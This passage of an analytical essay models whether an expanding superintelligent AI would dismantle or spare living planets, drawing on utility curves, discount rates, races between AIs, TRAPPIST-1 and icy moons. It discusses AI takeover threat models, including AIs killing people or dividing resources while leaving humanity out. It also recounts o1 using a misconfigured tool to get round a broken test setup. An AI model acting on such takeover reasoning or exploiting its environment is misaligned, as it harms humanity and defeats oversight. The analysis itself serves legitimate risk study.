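where $u'(R)$ is the value of one more unit of resources to an agent that already has $R$. Everything depends on whether $u'(R)$ falls as $R$ grows. The table compares three agents, each deciding about a single Earth-sized planet (own calculation). Each row has its own scale, so the numbers are comparable only from left to right.

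| Value of resources | Loss with 1 system | Loss with 100 systems | Loss with 10^21 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: each kilogram counts equally | 2 × 10^-4 | 2 × 10^-4 | 2 × 10^-4 |
| Logarithmic: each doubling counts equally | 2 × 10^-4 | 2 × 10^-6 | 2 × 10^-25 |
| Saturating: nearly satisfied after a few systems | 7 × 10^-5 | 7 × 10^-48 | practically zero |

The linear agent compares the living planet with one Earth mass of whatever it makes. It would make the same choice with one star or with 10^21, so the abundance of other stars gives it no reason to spare the planet. Yudkowsky and Greenblatt's critic describe this agent.

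A linear agent would spare the planet only if it valued a living world as highly as about 6 × 10^24 kilograms of its usual product. A preference worth a few tonnes would not change the decision. If $W$ is zero, the agent dismantles the planet once its machines have no better use.

### An agent that can have enough

Christiano's reply works for the other two agents when only one planet is at stake. As they become richer, that planet's material is worth less to them, while $W$ can stay the same. For the logarithmic agent, the reply doesn't extend to a rule of sparing all living planets, because that rule gives up the same share of material however many systems the agent owns. The saturating agent would lose almost nothing even by sparing them all.

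*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that an AI is unlikely to stay satisfied. According to *Can the AI be satisfied*, an AI with many goals would want the rest of the universe if even one of them were insatiable. It could also have a goal it is never completely certain of having achieved, or something it wants to defend until the end of time against aliens who may never come. Even an AI that only wanted a particular car to be red could spend endless energy checking the paint and building defences around the car.

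These arguments show that the AI would always find some use for another planet, but not that the use would outweigh $W$. The gain from greater certainty in particular is bounded. Suppose there is one chance in a million that somebody will repaint the car, and doubling the AI's resources would halve that chance. For an AI with 10^21 systems, one more Earth mass would then reduce the danger by about 2 × 10^-31 (own calculation). A very faint interest in living worlds or a very slight risk of an accident during the work would outweigh that. The AI would behave like the linear agent only if it had a goal that kept gaining value in proportion to resources, and even that goal could have so little weight that $W$ exceeds it.

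Yudkowsky adds, in an essay for MIRI, that modest aims may not last. An AI that settles for a good enough result could build a successor that doesn't, since the successor would deliver a good enough result too, much as a lazy person might employ a tireless servant. This is a real possibility, but the AI could also get a good enough result in many ways without building such a successor.

Yudkowsky also argues that training an AI to solve hard problems makes it relentless. His example is o1, a model that OpenAI tested in 2024 on breaking into computers. One of the target programs had failed to start, so o1 found a misconfigured tool on the test system and used it to start a new copy that would print the secret o1 was supposed to steal. He compares this to Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn because doing so is part of searching for a win.

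The o1 episode is good evidence of persistence, but it is weak evidence that a system would keep seeking more without limit, because the task had a definite end. Some game-playing programs do ease off once they are sure to win. HexHex, which plays the board game Hex, often doesn't take the quickest route at that point, because it was trained only to maximize its chance of winning and a faster win wouldn't increase that chance. Its developers had trouble training it to finish sooner.

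An agent that stopped benefiting from more resources after acquiring a few star systems would be unlikely to reach most of the distant planets with life, though it might still ruin the planet where it started.

### An impatient agent

Suppose an agent values a gain less by a fraction $r$ for each year it has to wait. A yearly benefit $b$ that continues indefinitely is worth $b/r$ to it today. If dismantling a planet requires a one-off outlay $C$, the work is worthwhile when

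$$\frac{b}{r} > C, \quad\text{or}\quad r < \frac{b}{C}.$$

The highest acceptable discount rate is one divided by the payback time. Cold radiators for computers, the most plausible use for a planet's bulk, give the following limits (own calculation):

| Situation | Payback time | Agent dismantles if it discounts by less than |
|---|---|---|
| Has used only the planets' heavy elements, lifts at the minimum energy | 7 years | 14 percent a year |
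| The same, using ten times the minimum | 70 years | 1.4 percent a year |
| Has the Sun's heavy elements too, lifts at the minimum energy | 420 years | 0.2 percent a year |

The true limits are somewhat lower, since turning rock into radiators takes time. The roughly 28,000 years needed to dismantle the whole planet matter less than one might expect, because the expander spends energy on each tonne only as it lifts it, and begins to benefit from the early loads long before the last ones leave.

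An agent above the limit doesn't dismantle the planet, and it never will unless the inputs to its calculation change. It may still let life on the planet die, since it has no more reason than before to leave a gap in its swarm.

On the planet where an AI starts, impatience has the opposite effect. Sparing that planet delays everything else, and Christiano lists high discount rates among the reasons an AI might kill people. Greenblatt agrees that a small motive to spare people may fail if a month's delay loses the AI much more than a millionth of what it values. Losing a millionth a month is a discount rate of only 0.0012 percent a year. At that rate, a gain keeps half its value after 58,000 years (own calculation), so an AI could be very patient by human standards and still find a month too long to wait. Greenblatt adds that the most impatient AIs would have less reason to seize power and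 more reason to accept a deal.

Such an AI would want the parts of its home planet that it can use quickly, mainly material near the surface and water for cooling. It could wreck the biosphere within years and leave nearly all of the rock behind.

### An agent in a race

An expansion that has competitors loses a lot from even a short delay, and Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

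Suppose two AIs start with equal industries that double every week, and one pauses for two days to protect a planet. Its industry falls to 82 percent of its rival's, so its share of the total drops from 50 to 45 percent. If the two later divide the universe in that proportion, the AI that paused loses a twentieth of the universe. An expander with no rivals would lose about one part in a trillion by waiting two days (own calculation).

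Soares expects few drawn-out fights over resources, since a single AI may quickly gain a decisive advantage. Another commenter there suggests that several AIs could agree on how to divide the gains and leave humanity out of the negotiations. An agreement would remove the pressure to race, but the planet would survive only if at least one party wanted it to.

Whether an expander racing rivals would dismantle an inhabited planet depends on how the race is won. If it is won by reaching unclaimed stars first, the expander needs probes, and a small asteroid can supply the material for them, so it would leave the planet for later. If it is won by having the most matter in weapons or defences, the planet becomes more attractive than its share of the system's mass suggests.

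The heat limit keeps a large planet from yielding material much faster than a small one. If its surface were at 2,000 K and half the power became heat, the Earth would yield as much rock every ten years as the asteroid belt contains. An expander already dismantling Mercury, Venus, Mars and the Moon would increase its yearly supply of rock by about a fifth by adding the Earth (own calculation). After 30 years it would have removed only 0.1 percent of the Earth, but that rock might be what counts in a short race.

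Sparing a planet is also less effective when a rival might dismantle it. If the rival would do so with probability $q$, an expander that spares the planet can expect only a fraction $1 - q$ of the benefit of keeping it intact, and the rival may gain the material. Two expanders that both cared slightly about living worlds could therefore destroy them anyway, unless each could trust the other to hold back.

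### Later or never

The old reply that a superintelligence would mine the asteroids first is a claim about $D$. But $D$ shrinks as the easier sources run out or machines become plentiful, so a planet that isn't worth dismantling at first can be well worth dismantling later.

The planet is permanently safe only if the other terms protect it. The energy needed to dismantle it is too small to deter an expander that wants matter and already has a swarm. Fixed costs are also unlikely to deter one, because it can design the machines once and reuse them on every planet. That leaves a low $M$, as with an agent that has had enough or only wants light, or a high $W$. If $M$ is low and $W$ isn't positive, the planet stays whole but its life is not safe.

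A patient expander that is unsure about $W$ has a good reason to wait, because dismantling a living planet is irreversible and the rock will last for billions of years. Lighting the Earth for a million years would use about four hours of solar output (own calculation), if collectors behind the Earth caught the light that misses it. Dismantling the Earth would use at least 7.6 days of solar output.

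Waiting still protects the planet less than it seems to, because the expander can reconsider as often as it likes and has to choose dismantling only once. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of choosing this every thousand years, the planet would have less than a one percent chance of lasting five billion years (own calculation).

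## How does the answer change around other stars and for other aims?

The Sun is brighter than most stars. About three quarters of the stars in the galaxy are red dwarfs, which are small, cool and dim, so a planet must orbit very close to one to be warm enough for liquid water. These differences change nearly every ratio between a living planet and its star. The answer also changes if life is inside an icy moon, where it may need no sunlight, or if the expander is still spreading and has little use for matter yet.

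### A temperate planet of a red dwarf

TRAPPIST-1 is a red dwarf about 41 light-years away with seven known planets, all roughly the size of Earth. The fourth planet from the star, TRAPPIST-1 e, gets about two thirds as much light per square metre as Earth does.

Nobody knows whether it has life, or even air. *JWST-TST DREAMS* (2025) looks for atmospheres that would fit data from the James Webb Space Telescope, but patches on the star's surface contaminate the signal. According to *Atmospheric Reconnaissance of TRAPPIST-1 f with JWST NIRISS SOSS* (2026), researchers disagree about whether any of the seven planets has kept a significant atmosphere. Anderson (2026), in *1st atmosphere detected on Earth-like, habitable-zone world*, reports an atmosphere on LHS 1140 b, a temperate rocky planet orbiting another red dwarf.

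The planets' masses are unusually well known. The planets pull on one another, so each passes in front of the star slightly early or late. *Refining the transit timing and photometric analysis of TRAPPIST-1* (Agol, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) used 447 of these passages to work out the masses to within about three to six percent. TRAPPIST-1 e has 0.69 times the Earth's mass and 0.92 times its radius. *Radial velocity detection of the TRAPPIST-1 planetary system with SPIRou and NIRPS* (L'Heureux, Doyon and colleagues, 2026) checked these masses against the star's wobble. Its data were too noisy to pick out single planets, but the combined pull of all seven agrees with the earlier result. The check takes the ratios between the planets' masses from the timing work, so it is only partly independent.

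The planet's share of the starlight follows from the same geometry as the Earth's (own calculation):

$$\left(\frac{5{,}868\ \text{km}}{2 \times 4.376\ \text{million km}}\right)^2 \approx \frac{1}{2.2\ \text{million}}$$

This is about 1,000 times the Earth's share. The heavy elements take three steps (own calculation):

1. The star has 0.0898 times the Sun's mass, or about 29,900 Earth masses.
2. *Temperate Earth-sized planets transiting a nearby ultracool dwarf star* (2016) found that its iron content matches the Sun's within the error of measurement, and *The Isotopic and Elemental Abundances of Planet-Host Star TRAPPIST-1* (2026) calls its composition generally solar-like. If 1.49 percent of the star is heavy elements, as in the gas that formed the Sun, it contains about 445 Earth masses of them.
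3. The seven planets add 6.45 Earth masses. Together they have 1.4 percent of the system's heavy elements, about 36 times the share of the Sun's four rocky planets.

The next table compares the two living-planet cases. The last two rows assume that the surface is at 2,000 K and that half the power becomes heat (own calculation).

| | Earth and the Sun | TRAPPIST-1 e and its star |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the starlight that lands on the planet | 1 in 2.2 billion | 1 in 2.2 million |
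| Share of all heavy elements | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 650 |
| Share of known heavy elements outside the star | about 1 percent | 11 percent |
| Binding energy, in the star's own output | 7.6 days | about 19 years |
| Time to dismantle | 28,000 years | 17,000 years |
| Share of the star's output used at the start | 2 millionths | 0.4 percent |

The work needs energy equal to nineteen years of the star's output, but the heat limit spreads this over so long that dismantling never takes more than a small part of the starlight. Even dismantling all seven planets at once would use only about three percent at first (own calculation).

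TRAPPIST-1 e receives a larger share of its star's light than the Earth does, but TRAPPIST-1 emits about 1,800 times less light than the Sun. The planet therefore receives only 9.5 × 10^16 watts, a little over half of what the Earth receives. Sparing it would take a larger fraction of the light from an expander that owned only that system than sparing the Earth would take from one that owned only the solar system. An expander with many stars would lose less of its total light by sparing TRAPPIST-1 e than by sparing the Earth.

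A badly designed swarm would lose a larger share of the light at TRAPPIST-1 than at the Sun. A moving gap at 0.39 of the planet's distance from the star, the same ratio as Mercury's distance to the Earth's, would let out about 2.5 × 10^-4 of the starlight, 17 times the fraction for the Earth. Collectors also could not easily hover out of the way. TRAPPIST-1 gives off so little light for its mass that a sheet would have to weigh less than 0.005 grams per square metre for the light to hold it up, about 1/160 of the limit at the Sun (own calculation).

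### A system with no known giant planets or asteroids

The Sun's giant planets contain about 40 times as much heavy material as its rocky planets, but at TRAPPIST-1 the only known supply of such material outside the star is the seven rocky planets. Of these, TRAPPIST-1 e would be the third easiest to take apart, after the two smallest, d and h, which together have about 0.7 Earth masses.

An expander that wanted several Earth masses of rock would therefore soon reach the living planet. Mining the star would be very slow. Lifting enough gas for one Earth mass of heavy elements would take at least 8.6 million years of the star's energy output, compared with 6,700 years for the Sun (own calculation). Fusing the lifted hydrogen could again supply the power instead.

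A complete swarm of collectors at TRAPPIST-1 e's distance from the star, however, would have only about the mass of the asteroid Ceres, even with Armstrong and Sandberg's generous allowance of 3.9 kilograms per square metre. The builders could get that mass by removing about a thousandth of the lifeless outermost planet, TRAPPIST-1 h. With the other assumptions of the Mercury model, this would take around 55 years. Taking the same amount from TRAPPIST-1 e would mean stripping its whole surface to a depth of more than a kilometre, which would kill whatever lived there while leaving 99.9 percent of the planet in place (own calculation).

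The best use for the rest of the planet would be cold radiators for computers, and the star's dimness would make the gain larger but slower to arrive. Adding TRAPPIST-1 e to radiators made from the other six planets would raise the computing rate by about three percent, ten times the gain from adding the Earth to the Sun's other planets. But cold radiators have to be far from the star, and the planet orbits so deep in the star's gravity that moving a kilogram out takes about 1,360 million joules, more than 40 times the energy needed to lift it off the planet. Recovering the energy used for both steps would take about 30,000 years (own calculation). Such a small star will shine for trillions of years, so an expander willing to wait would still gain, but an impatient one would leave the planet where it is.

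All this depends on the system being as bare as it looks, and the searches leave a lot of room:

- **Giant planets.** L'Heureux and colleagues rule out anything heavier than Saturn on orbits of up to 2.7 years, but a planet like Neptune could still orbit beyond about 20 days. It would have roughly twice as much heavy material as the seven known planets together.
- **Small bodies.** *Searching for a dusty cometary belt around TRAPPIST-1 with ALMA* (2019) found no dust from a belt of comets, with an upper limit of 20 Earth masses. The Sun's asteroid belt has only about a 50,000th of that mass, so a belt large enough for many swarms could easily have gone unnoticed.

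It is also unclear how common such systems are. Agol and colleagues note that astronomers found this one in a survey of only 50 nearby stars of its type, which suggests that either such systems are common or the astronomers were lucky. If they are common and often have life, planets with life contain a larger share of all heavy elements than the Solar System suggests.

### Life inside an icy moon

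Jupiter's moon Europa probably has an ocean under its ice. Nobody has found life there, but a similar moon could have some. Such a moon would seem easy to mine because its gravity is weak. An expander that considered only gravity would mine a moon with life long before a planet with life.

Whether it really would depends on where it wants the material. The table compares Jupiter's four large moons (own calculation).

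| Moon | Mass in Earth masses | Million joules per kilogram to take it apart | Further million joules to leave Jupiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Io | 0.015 | 2.0 | 150 |
| Europa | 0.008 | 1.2 | 94 |
| Ganymede | 0.025 | 2.3 | 59 |
| Callisto | 0.018 | 1.8 | 34 |

Europa is the easiest of the four to use for building near Jupiter, but it ranks third for sending material elsewhere, behind even the Earth in energy per kilogram. Europa would be most at risk if an expander were taking Jupiter apart, because the expander would want industry nearby.

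The ice would also slow the work, because machines standing on it must keep it frozen. If the surface stayed at 200 K and half the power became heat, removing a 20-kilometre layer of ice would take about 13,000 years (own calculation). The expander could avoid this by putting its radiators in orbit or letting the ice boil off, though boiling it takes more energy than lifting it.

The larger difference is in how much the expander would give up to spare life. Europa's ocean stays liquid mainly because Jupiter's gravity flexes the moon and heats it, so a Dyson swarm around the Sun might not affect any life there. The expander would not have to leave a gap in the swarm, install lamps or shield the moon from heat. If four moons of Europa's mass in every system had life, the expander would give up only about one part in 160,000 of the heavy elements by sparing them all (own calculation).

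An expander that wanted only light would therefore, by default, kill the life on an Earth-like planet but leave the life in an icy moon alone.

But the flexing that heats Europa depends on Io and Ganymede, whose regular pull keeps Europa's orbit slightly oval. An expander that dismantled those two lifeless moons could end the heating without touching Europa. The life there would still have a long time left, because an ocean 100 kilometres deep would take about 90 million years to freeze, even without heat from radioactive rock (own calculation).

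Smaller living moons might be in more danger. Saturn's moon Enceladus, which also has an ocean, is about 500 kilometres across and has a ninth of the mass of Ceres. Its gravity is so weak that it resembles the asteroids where a newly arrived probe would begin. A probe that relied on strong sunlight would start closer to the star, but one with its own fusion reactor might well start on such a moon.

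### What spreading requires

Armstrong and Sandberg calculated what it would take to send probes from the Sun to every galaxy within reach. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, which copies itself on arrival. They reason that an acorn weighing about a gram can already build a large structure from sunlight and soil. The rest of the probe is mostly fuel for slowing down, since fixed launchers near the Sun provide the initial speed.

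| How the probe slows down | Mass at launch | Speed, as a share of light's | Galaxies in reach | Solar output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50 percent | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80 percent | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 99 percent | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket | 1 kilogram | 99 percent | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

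The times hold if a third of the sunlight becomes usable power and the launchers waste half of that power. The probes without rockets would rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them relative to the most distant galaxies.

The probes would need very little material. The heaviest fleet, 1.5 billion fusion probes, would weigh 2.3 × 10^13 kilograms, as much as an asteroid 2.6 kilometres across, or four trillionths of the Earth's mass. If each replicator weighed 500 tonnes, the upper limit, launching the fleet would take as much energy as the Sun emits in 11,400 years, but the fleet would still have less than half the mass of Ceres. A complete swarm isn't necessary either. With a thousandth of the collectors, the six hours needed to power the launches would become about eight months (own calculation).

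The fission probes are a partial exception, because uranium is rare. If the probes could use only uranium-235, the scarce form that splits easily, the fleet would use up about a third of what Armstrong and Sandberg estimate Mercury contains. Reactors that use ordinary uranium would reduce this to a fraction of a percent (own calculation). An expander with fusion could avoid the problem.

A dimmer star could also power the fusion launches. At TRAPPIST-1, they would use the star's entire output for about 15 months (own calculation). An expander that could choose would probably launch from a brighter star and leave the red dwarfs until later.

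Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust one of the two weakest parts of their plan, along with rocket efficiency. At 99 percent of the speed of light, a grain of about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe, so their plan sends 40 probes to each galaxy. The number needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust. With ten times as many dangerous grains, their formula gives about 7 × 10^14 probes for each of the farthest galaxies (own calculation). They accept that leaving our local group of galaxies would then be problematic.

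Travel within a galaxy takes much less energy and material. Sending a fusion probe with a 30-gram replicator to each of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars at a tenth of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a second, and about as much material as a rock 300 metres across (own calculation). Even sending a thousand probes to each star would take only about three minutes of solar output.

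The plan also needs very few launch sites. In traditional models, probes hop from star to star, stopping at each to gather resources. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that two or three stages are enough to reach every accessible star, because the main difference between a distant target and a near one is travel time. Most systems would then only receive probes, and their planets, with or without life, would contribute nothing to the spread.

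### When full use begins

In Olson's model, the first wave of probes never stops at planets. These probes scoop up thin gas as they fly, copy themselves and, in the most ambitious version, fuse the light elements they collect into heavy ones. At set intervals they release a second kind of probe, which slows down, multiplies and takes over the surrounding matter. The expansion then uses this matter as fuel, turning it into radiation.

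Olson describes the region in full use at time $t$, for an expansion that began at $t'$ and spreads at speed $v$, by its volume

$$V = \frac{4\pi}{3}\left(\int_{t'}^{\,t-T}\frac{v}{a(t'')}\,dt''\right)^3$$

where $a$ allows for the growth of the universe. This is a sphere whose edge trails the first probes by a delay $T$. Inside it, the remaining fuel shrinks exponentially, by the same proportion each year.

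In Olson's scenarios, the expansion converts one to five percent of all cosmic matter. Most of that matter is dark matter, which is assumed to be out of reach, so the expansion would use roughly 6 to 30 percent of ordinary matter (own calculation). Stars contain less than 10 percent of ordinary matter, so the higher figures would require collecting gas between stars and galaxies. In such an economy, a living planet counts only as fuel, in proportion to its mass.

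A planet's fate then depends on $T$. Olson (2018), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, sets $T$ at ten million years and describes this as ample time to colonize a galaxy. That is reasonable for a whole galaxy, since Vidal and colleagues estimate that a single crossing at a tenth of the speed of light would take a million years. But the value is an assumption, and Olson notes that setting it to zero would hardly affect the results. $T$ is also the time until the changes become visible from far away, and a particular planet could lose its light or its rock much sooner.

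Life that needs starlight would be in danger once a swarm around its star was complete, which might happen within a century of a probe's arrival. Life under the ice of a moon might last until the expander wanted the moon's material or dismantled its neighbours. Both dangers could come before the galaxy was in full use.

The expander's aims decide whether that phase comes early, late or never:

- **An AI accident.** Olson suggests that the expansion could start by mistake, with a self-improving AI that has a crude goal and finds no reason to stop at the edge of its planet or galaxy. It would probably begin full use as soon as it could.
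- **A race of short hops.** The economist Robin Hanson has argued that settlers who move from star to star will evolve to expand quickly and leave nothing useful behind. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that with only two or three stages there is little time for such habits to evolve, so the original aims are more likely to survive.
- **Keeping others out.** A civilization might occupy the universe just to stop rivals or its own breakaway groups from doing so. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine "police probes" that stay unobtrusive and use almost nothing. Life-bearing planets could survive such an expansion indefinitely.

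After a long delay, an expander might return to a world of animals and find a technological species there, unless it had kept watch. Ten million years ago, the ancestors of humans were apes that made no stone tools.
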